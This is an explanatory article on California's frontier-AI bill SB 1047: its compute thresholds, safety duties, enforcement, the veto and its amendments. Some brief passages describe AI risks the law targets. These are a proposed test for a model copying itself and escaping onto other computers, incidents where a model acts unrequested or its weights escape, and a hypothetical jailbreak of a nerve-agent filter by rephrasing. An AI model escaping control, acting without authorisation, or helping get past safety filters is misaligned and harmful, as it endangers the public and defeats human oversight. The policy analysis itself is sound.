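# California's SB 1047, Its Veto, and the Retreat from Pre-Deployment Obligations for Frontier AI

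## What a pre-deployment obligation is, and what US law required of AI developers in early 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed legal duties on the companies building the largest artificial intelligence models. Some of those duties would have applied before a company began training a model, and others before it released one. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's duties, and in 2026 legislators proposed ways to restore some of them.

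A pre-deployment obligation is a legal duty that a developer must meet before it trains, uses or releases a model. Such duties range from posting a document on a website to waiting for a government agency's permission. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would not have required developers to get permission.

### Frontier models and training compute

The laws in question concern frontier models, which are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at Newsom's request, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and then serve as the base for many products. In the spring of 2024, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of SB 1047,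 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

"Most capable" is awkward to use in a statute, because the frontier keeps moving and a model can be strong at one thing and weak at another. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total doesn't depend on how fast the computers ran.

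The threshold in the US measures is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. One Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 chips a year, and in practice it would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

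Training compute helps predict a model's capability because of what researchers call scaling laws. As compute increases, a model's errors in predicting its data fall in a fairly regular way, and models with fewer such errors tend to be more capable. This pattern holds for average performance, but the link is looser for any single task, as Wiener conceded in the explanation that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed. Legislators worry about particular tasks, such as designing a pathogen.

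The stronger case for compute is practical. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, so a law can attach duties at that point, whereas nobody can test what a model does until the model exists. The firm that rents out the chips can check the amount without seeing any trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a special exemption.

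Compute is still a crude measure of danger. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute each year, and a small model built for a harmful purpose can be more dangerous than a large one. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use the compute threshold as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and to decide on safeguards by other means, such as testing what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position, arguing that compute is a less direct indicator of risk than capability but far easier to measure. Newsom later objected to the use of model size when he vetoed SB 1047.

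People can also disagree about which operations to count. Developers refine a model further after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this work can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would still leave this work out of the total, partly because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and one of its recitals includes this work in the total.

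In April 2024, no AI model had reached the 10^26 threshold. Wiener's explanation put the largest existing models at about 10^25. Training compute had been growing roughly fourfold a year, which would close that tenfold gap in about twenty months. As late as February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above the threshold, though developers have since crossed it. SB 1047 also used 10^26, together with a test of training cost.

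### From publishing a plan to asking permission

Once a law has settled which models it covers, it has to specify what their developers must do. The main options run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Publish a plan. A company posts a document explaining how it checks new models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Follow the plan. If the document promises a month of testing by outside specialists, the company breaks the law by releasing the model after a week.
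3. Take reasonable care. A developer whose own staff got round a model's safety filter in an afternoon, and who shipped it anyway, could be liable even if its plan never mentioned filters.
4. Do not release a model if the risk is unreasonable. That developer would have to hold the model back until it had fixed the filter, whether or not anyone had come to harm.
5. Pass an outside audit. An independent firm inspects the developer's tests and security and reports whether they meet the required standard.
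6. Obtain state approval. A public agency reviews the test results, and the model stays unreleased until the agency agrees.

A pre-deployment obligation is a licence only if it requires the state's approval before release. The developer has to wait for that approval, so an agency can in effect refuse by doing nothing. A ban on unreasonably risky releases resembles a licence in that it can also keep a model off the market, but the developer judges the risk first and may release the model without asking anyone. If the state disagrees, it has to go to court and persuade a judge.

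The ranking is approximate. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own vague plan may constrain the company less than a duty of reasonable care would. Laws also combine these duties, and when each one applies can matter as much as how strong it is. For example, an audit a year after release doesn't protect people who used the model before then.

Reasonable care was already a legal duty. It is the standard in negligence law, and it means the care a prudent person would have taken in the circumstances. As the committee's staff noted, California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and nothing in that rule exempts software companies. But an ordinary negligence suit comes after an injury, and the injured person must show that the developer's carelessness caused it, which is hard to prove about a model that millions of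 people use. Writing the standard into an AI statute can let the state act earlier and can spell out what care involves.

### What applied in early 2024

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for AI licensing a year before California took up the question. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after his company launched ChatGPT. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He also agreed that the licensing agency for AI should be able to take a licence away.

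Senator John Kennedy then pressed the witnesses for specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about a new agency. She preferred to have existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI, although she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

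When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a licensing scheme could work, Altman answered that he wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. By artificial general intelligence, he meant systems about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.

Two years later, Altman was back in the Senate and, according to two press reports, no longer wanted the licence. The reports differ on what he called "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he meant prior government approval of models. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he meant proposals that would make developers vet their own systems before release. The difference matters because a person could sensibly reject government approval but accept a requirement that developers do their own vetting.

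Congress did not create the agency. In July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a list of safety commitments, which the legal publisher JD Supra described as non-binding. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the firm test their systems before release. An accompanying document narrowed the commitments considerably. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the commitments that mention particular systems cover only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. Models already on the market were not covered.

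Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents tie safeguards to the results of capability tests and describe conditions under which the company would hold a model back. But the company chooses the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. Altman had acknowledged this arrangement at the 2023 hearing, when he told senators that OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 after finishing its training, partly to decide what the standards for release should be.

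The one federal duty aimed specifically at frontier developers came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. In the text printed in the Federal Register (2023), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The reports had to cover:

- training under way or planned, and the security around it
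- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, along with any measures the company took to meet its safety objectives

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No known general-purpose model had reached the higher threshold by early 2024, so the order mattered mostly for what companies were planning. A company with alarming test results had to send them to the government, but the reporting duty did not require it to wait for a reply or withhold the model.

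An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, and this one lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Altman seems comfortable with voluntary review. He calls the review of Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

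When SB 1047 came before its first committees, frontier developers in California were subject to general negligence law and a federal reporting duty that the next president could cancel. No federal or California law specific to frontier models required them to write a safety plan, follow one, or withhold a model they knew to be dangerous.

### How a California bill becomes law

A bill begins in one of the legislature's two chambers, the 40-member Senate or the 80-member Assembly. Policy committees hear it first and can amend it; the Senate Judiciary Committee took up SB 1047 on 2 April 2024. A bill that would cost the state money, as this one would, must also pass an appropriations committee, where many bills fail with little debate. An ordinary bill then needs a majority of all the chamber's members, and the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first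 must vote to accept the changes. The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. For bills passed at the end of a two-year session, in August of an even-numbered year, the governor's deadline is 30 September. The governor cannot veto only part of a policy bill. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so for more than four decades, so in practice the author of a vetoed bill has to start again with a new one. The next two-year session opens on 7 December 2026.

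## SB 1047: what the bill passed in August 2024 would have required

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes a day later. The final, enrolled text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill would have added a chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22602 of that chapter contains the definitions, section 22603 contains nearly everything a developer would have had to do, and section 22606 covers enforcement.

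If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, like that year's other ordinary bills (CalChamber, 2024). Yearly audits and the largest fines would have started a year later.

To illustrate the bill's duties, suppose a fictional company called Tamarack plans to begin training a model in June 2025 and release it in February 2026. Training will take 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $200 million at average cloud computing prices.

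### Which models it covered

Tamarack's model would be a "covered model" because it passes both tests in section 22602(e): training takes more than 10^26 operations, and the computing costs more than $100 million. The cost test counts only computing, not engineers' salaries, and a company that owns its chips would still use the market price of renting them. The developer estimates the cost itself, and the estimate must be reasonable.

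At first, the two tests would have covered roughly the same models. A press release from California Senate District 11, which Wiener represents, put the cost of training at the 10^26 threshold at over $100 million. The cost test would have mattered more over time, because computing gets cheaper. If rental prices fell by half before June 2025, Tamarack's training run would cost exactly $100 million, and the company would have no duties under section 22603, even though the model would be just as capable.

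From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million cost threshold would have moved only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the near-final text, the blogger thezvi was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by then. He concluded that the agency could exempt more models by raising the compute threshold, but could not cover cheaper ones by lowering it.

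The bill set a separate test for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million, would become the developer of a new covered model and take on the full set of duties. At Tamarack's prices, that many operations would cost $30 million. A software firm that spent $1 million adapting Tamarack's model for hospitals would be far below both thresholds. Calvin stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, that no agency could lower the $10 million floor.

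The bill is less clear about who would have been responsible for the hospital version. Many of the duties extend to "covered model derivatives", a term for copies and modified versions, and thezvi reads the text as making the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes. That was probably the intention, but the wording is muddled. Under section 22602(f), a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. On a literal reading, the $1 million hospital version is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. Tamarack's safety plan would still have had to cover such versions, because it had to assess the risks of changes that people make after training.

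### What counted as a critical harm

The duties concerned only what section 22602(g) calls critical harms. A covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be one of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
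- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Harm from a biased hiring tool or a convincing fake video would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so Tamarack would not have been responsible for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook. Calvin explains that this exception does not cover work only an expert could do, such as piecing together obscure virology papers into a way to make and release a bioweapon. A second exception covered harm involving a model that was one part of a larger piece of software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause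 the harm.

CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, complained on behalf of an industry coalition that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. A phishing campaign would qualify only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and also either hit critical infrastructure or ran with little human oversight. The objection is stronger against the last item on the list, because "comparable severity" gives a developer little to plan around. The bill also didn't specify how many deaths or injuries make "mass casualties", so the courts would have had to decide what both terms meant.

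### Before training

Under section 22603(a), Tamarack would have had several things to do before June 2025.

The company would need reasonable cybersecurity to stop outsiders from stealing, misusing or dangerously modifying the model. The protection had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who try to get into a network and stay there. Tamarack would clearly need a stricter password policy than a small online shop.

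Tamarack would also need to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Section 22602(k) defines this as stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives where the developer controls them. If Tamarack let the public download its model's weights, it would not have to switch off copies on other people's computers. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had tried to reassure open-source developers that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Thezvi agrees with this reading and finds it worrying, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Before a shutdown, Tamarack would also have to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company depended on the model.

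The most demanding item was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. It had to set out:

- the protections that Tamarack would use, which had to be good enough to amount to reasonable care
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk
- how the tests dealt with later modifications, and with people using the model to help build another dangerous one
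- the conditions under which Tamarack would carry out a full shutdown
- how Tamarack could change the protocol

The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. A rule that only 40 listed people can copy the weights, with two of them approving each copy, would meet that standard, but a statement that the company takes the security of its weights seriously would not. Tamarack could specify the tests later, because testing involves trial and error and the company could hardly know in June what it would need to try in December.

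Tamarack would then have to follow the protocol as written and name senior staff to ensure that employees and contractors complied. It would have to publish the protocol and send the same version to California's attorney general. The company could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the attorney general could ask for the full version. Because publication had to come before training, outsiders would have had a chance to criticise the protocol before there was a model to release.

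Finally, the company had to take reasonable care to put any other appropriate measures in place. The text never defines reasonable care, but section 22606(b) lists what a court would consider:

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

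All of these were "relevant but not conclusive". If every other company ran biological tests for four weeks and Tamarack ran them for two days, that would count against Tamarack. But Tamarack could not escape liability just by showing that every other company was equally careless.

CCIA doubted that the standard was workable, asking whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead if it could not completely rule out someone later using the model to cause a critical harm. I think the answer is fairly clear from the text, because the duty is to avoid *unreasonable* risk, and a developer that can't eliminate the risk may still have done what a prudent company would do. The harder problem is that prudent people disagree about how dangerous these models are, so a developer could not be sure in advance which risks a judge would consider unreasonable.

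If Tamarack rented its chips, the company renting them out would have duties too. Section 22604 applied to operators of large computing clusters, meaning those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 in under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- identify the customer and record how it was paying
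- assess whether it meant to train such a model
- be able to shut off the customer's training and models

The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years. CCIA warned that these rules would violate customers' privacy and drive customers away from US cloud companies. The bill would have let an operator accept corporate contact details instead of information about individuals, which partly addresses the privacy objection but not the concern about customers leaving.

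### Before release

Tamarack finishes training in December 2025. Under section 22603(b), it must then complete another round of duties before using the model for anything other than further training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law. These exceptions exist because the company has to run the model to find out whether running it is dangerous.

The duties therefore start before the public gets access. Tamarack's engineers would have to finish the safety work before using the new model to write code for the company's other products. They would probably also have to finish it before using the model to help design a successor, because the exception covers only training and evaluating the covered model itself.

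The safety work had four parts. Tamarack would have to:

1. Assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
2. Record the tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years.
3. Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.
4. Take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to it.

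The enrolled bill would have required developers to record and keep their test results, but not to publish them. Thezvi's summary incorrectly says that they would have had to publish them. The attorney general would still have received some of the findings in other ways.

Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from using a covered model outside those same exceptions, or making it available to customers or the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

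Suppose Tamarack's testers find that the model can coach someone with little training through most of the steps of making a nerve agent. The company adds a filter, but the testers get past it by rephrasing their questions. The release ban then very likely applies. Tamarack can keep running the model to test better filters, but it can't sell access to it or use it for other projects. If the testers can't get past the next filter, Tamarack can decide for itself that the remaining risk is reasonable and release the model in February.

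Most of the other duties require a developer to take reasonable care, whereas the ban depends on how much risk the model poses. A company could follow an excellent protocol and still be forbidden to release its model because the model was too dangerous. Calvin and thezvi both describe reasonable care as the standard for the whole bill, and in practice a court would probably have considered much the same evidence for both. But the difference would matter if a careful company discovered that none of its safeguards worked.

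Releasing the weights would have made the ban harder to satisfy. Tamarack could improve a filter or cut off a suspicious customer while the model stayed on its own computers, but once it published the weights, anyone with the skill could remove the filter, and Tamarack could not take the model back. The bill did not prohibit open release, but the company would have had to judge the model's risk with the modifications other people were likely to make.

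### After release

Tamarack releases the model in February 2026. Within 30 days, it has to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and then another every year while the model remains in use. The statement has to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, report the results of Tamarack's pre-release assessment, and explain how the signing officer checked that the company had complied. It must also assess the risk that following the protocol won't be enough. A company would have found this risk assessment awkward to write, because a frank answer could later become evidence against it and a bland one could look careless.

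Every year Tamarack would have had to review its protocol and reconsider its safeguards. If it made a material change to the protocol, it would have had 30 days to publish the new version and send it to the attorney general.

From 1 January 2026, Tamarack would also have to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have access to the company's unredacted documents, and the audit report would have to include any violations of section 22603 and an assessment of the company's internal controls. Tamarack would publish the report, again with permitted redactions. Since the release ban is part of section 22603, the auditor would almost certainly have to consider whether the model was too dangerous to release.

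The audit requirement had two limits. The bill called for an audit each year but didn't tie it to a release, so it seems Tamarack could have released the model in February and hired the auditor in the autumn. The state also had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so the first round would have relied on whatever auditors considered best practice.

Incidents had a much shorter deadline. Section 22603(g) gave a developer 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general, starting when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe that one had happened. Section 22602(c) defines this as an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

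- the model does something on its own that no user requested
- someone steals or misuses the model's weights, gains access to them without permission or releases them by accident, or the weights "escape"
- important technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The duty to report applies even if the developer is not at fault, nobody has been harmed, and the model has not been released. If a contractor stole a copy of Tamarack's weights in January, a month before launch, the company would probably have to report it. But it would not have to report that a model ignored an instruction and deleted a user's holiday photos, because that doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

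### What the attorney general could sue for

Under section 22606, the attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing in civil court. People injured by Tamarack's model could still have sued under ordinary negligence law, which the bill did not change, but it would have given them no separate right to sue over a missing protocol or a late audit.

The attorney general could seek a fine from a developer for a breach of section 22603 only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Violations before 2026 carried no such fine. The attorney general could seek a separate penalty under the bill's whistleblower rules, without showing harm or a threat, if the developer's conduct also violated the Labor Code.

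Section 22606(a)(1) did not require the harm to be a *critical* harm, though Thezvi's summary suggests it did. If Tamarack neglected its cybersecurity and a thief stole the weights as a result, the theft alone could be enough for a fine, even if the thief never used them. A developer's duties were about preventing catastrophes, but breaking one could expose it to a fine over a much smaller harm.

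For a first violation, the bill capped the fine at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at market prices at the time of training. For each later violation, the cap was 30%. Tamarack's computing cost $200 million, so the fine would be at most $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one.

A $20 million fine is only 4% of the $500 million in damage at the bottom of the critical-harm range. The attorney general could also have sought monetary damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. After a disaster, these damages would probably have cost Tamarack far more than the fine. Section 22606(c) would also have voided any terms of service that shifted this liability to Tamarack's customers.

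Without harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he describes as high but reachable when truly necessary. A judge might well stop Tamarack from releasing the model that coaches users on nerve agents, but it is less clear that one would step in because the company had published its protocol three weeks late. In that case, the attorney general might get only a declaration that the company had broken the law, and perhaps legal costs.

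Thezvi supports the bill but calls the limit on fines a big compromise, and finds it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after damage that could be catastrophic. The exception for imminent threats softens this somewhat. If Tamarack released the model with its broken filter and the police found a group using it to prepare an attack, the attorney general would not have to wait for the attack. But a company that skipped its tests would pay no fine if no harm or imminent threat resulted.

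Cluster operators and auditors would have faced smaller fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at a total of $10 million for related violations.

### What the Board of Frontier Models could do

The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. Under section 11547.6 of the Government Code, the board would have approved rules written by the Government Operations Agency before they took effect. It would have had no power to decide which models could go on the market.

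By the start of 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have had to update the number of operations at which a model, or a fine-tuned version of one, became a covered model, set binding requirements for audits, and issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to "consider" the guidance but not follow it. If it recommended a particular test for biological weapons, Tamarack could have used a different one, though it would have wanted a good explanation if it ended up in court.

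The board would have had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill, since people who work on frontier models often own shares in their employer.

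Developers did not have to send the board their protocols, test results or incident reports. The board could not inspect Tamarack, fine it, or order it to delay a release. It could only approve or hold up the agency's audit rules, compute thresholds and guidance, which applied to every developer.

### Who could stop a release

The attorney general was the official who would have known most about Tamarack's model, and section 22603 sets out when each document had to arrive:

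| What Tamarack sends | When |
|---|---|
| Redacted safety and security protocol | Before training starts |
| Revised protocol | Within 30 days of a material change |
| First statement of compliance | Within 30 days *after* first use or release |
| Redacted audit report | After each yearly audit, from 2026 |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident |

Tamarack would not have had to wait for a reply to any of these. It could have sent off its protocol on a Monday and begun training on the Tuesday. An attorney general who thought the protocol was hopeless could not have rejected it, and would have had to persuade a judge that Tamarack had violated the statute. Tamarack would also have decided for itself whether to release the model, and only a court could have overridden that decision.

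The bill had no approval step and was not a licensing law. The Assembly's privacy committee wrote in its June 2024 analysis that SB 1047 "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The committee was describing an earlier version that came closer to licensing, because it would have required developers from 2028 to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before release. The enrolled text dropped that requirement.

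This arrangement's weakness is timing. The attorney general would see the protocol before training but would have no right to advance notice of a release, and would not routinely receive the safety assessment results until up to a month afterwards. The attorney general could ask a court to block the February launch only after finding out that something was wrong.

The attorney general's most likely source would have been someone inside the company. Section 22607 would have barred developers from blocking employees' reports of section 22603 violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against employees who made them. Employees could also have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage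 these risks, so one of Tamarack's outside testers could have reported the broken filter while there was still time to ask a judge for an order. If nobody had reported it, Tamarack could have released the model on schedule, and the attorney general might not have learned what the testers had found until the compliance statement in March.

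## The opposition to SB 1047 and the amendments made in response

Wiener and the legislature's committees kept rewriting SB 1047 until a week before the final votes. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions, five in each chamber, between 20 March and 22 August 2024. Many opponents objected to wording that amendments removed a few weeks later, so an objection could be accurate when made but outdated by September. Some amendments made the bill stricter.

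### The bill at its first hearing

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 2 April. The committee's staff analysis describes a bill that worked quite differently from the one that reached Newsom.

An early version of the bill started with a "positive safety determination", which required a developer to determine, before training a covered model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was roughly the ability to help someone cause what later versions called a critical harm, if doing so would be much harder without such a model. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

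A developer that could rule this out would certify so under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. If it made a good-faith mistake, it would still comply with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the remaining requirements.

The original bill required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in a model to set up cybersecurity, a kill switch and a written safety protocol. The developer also had to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practice and any standards a new state office might write. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not train the model. The final bill restricted the use and release of dangerous models but did not ban training them.

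The new office was the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed developers' certificates, written safety standards, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general on possible violations. It would also have drafted model instructions for juries in lawsuits by injured people.

As amended on 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. This wording worried developers because assurance sounds like a promise about results, and a company can take every sensible precaution and still be unable to promise that nothing will go wrong.

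An earlier version of the bill set maximum penalties at 10% and 30% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The final bill kept the percentages but applied them to a different cost. Under the earlier version, a developer could be penalized even if it had not hurt anyone.

The bill had few opponents at this stage. The committee's staff recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" and opposition from a coalition of industry associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The committee passed the bill 9–0.

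### Changes from April to July

In April, Wiener renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer could skip it and accept the full set of duties. He also added an easier way to qualify. Tamarack, the fictional company from the previous section, could have claimed the exemption if it expected its new model to be no more capable in general than an existing model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities, and to perform worse than that model on every relevant benchmark.

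The California Chamber of Commerce thought the exemption was still unworkable, because a developer had to claim it before training but could hardly know what the model would be able to do until afterward. The chamber called this a catch-22 and said it would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. That was an exaggeration, because a company could train without the exemption if it met the other duties.

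Still, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with the chamber about the timing and removed the exemption in June. The chamber had probably wanted a different remedy, since this change made every covered model subject to the full set of duties.

The privacy committee also made the bill stricter in other ways. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee's staff worried that a court might read this as only a duty to try. The committee replaced it with a plain prohibition. It also added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a model.

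The certificate requirement entered the printed text on 20 June. By 3 July, after the Assembly Judiciary Committee had amended the bill, it instead required developers to hire an auditor every year, according to the digest reproduced by Plural Policy. The amended bill kept the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic had the clearest influence on the final text. In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill but would if the legislature adopted all of the company's proposed changes.

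Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers should have a safety plan, the public should know how the plan works, and companies should have a reason to make it effective. It objected to the state judging plans before anything had gone wrong. It proposed instead that companies write their own plans and that the state step in before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

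Anthropic based its argument partly on its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting and still found ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that state officials with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse. Under a liability rule, it said, the people who know the models best would decide how to prevent a disaster and would have a financial reason to decide well.

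The proposal has a serious weakness. Anthropic recommended it to sceptics of catastrophic risk on the ground that they could decline to guard against dangers they don't believe in, "at their own peril". But if a sceptical company is wrong about biological weapons, most of the victims will be people who had no say in its safety plan. Damages also deter a company only up to what it can pay, and a disaster on the scale the bill addressed could cost more than the company is worth.

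Wicks's committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that adopted much of Anthropic's list, and the new text appeared on 19 August. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The main changes since the spring were as follows:

| Amended text | What went | What replaced it | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 June | Coverage of any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations | A $100 million cost test alongside the compute threshold | Start-ups and open-source developers |
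| 20 June | Exemption for models certified as safe before training | Duties for every covered model | The Chamber of Commerce attacked the exemption; the privacy committee chose the remedy |
| 20 June | Broad shutdown duty that worried open-source developers | Shutdown limited to derivatives the developer controls | The Chamber of Commerce and open-source developers |
| 3 July | Auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2028 and later from 2026 | The change followed the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing |
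| 19 August | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency | Anthropic |
| 19 August | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance | Anthropic and start-up investors |
| 19 August | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic |
| 19 August | Fines without any harm | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| 19 August | Fine-tuning test based on compute alone | An added cost test of $10 million | Anthropic |

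Anthropic also didn't get several changes it wanted. It had asked for 15 days to report safety incidents, arguing that a shorter deadline could distract the people dealing with them, but the bill kept the 72-hour deadline. The bill also kept the duties on cloud companies and the open-ended item about harms of "comparable severity". Anthropic wanted whistleblower protection for direct employees only, arguing that "any contractor or subcontractor" could include a food vendor, but the legislature kept contractors in the bill.

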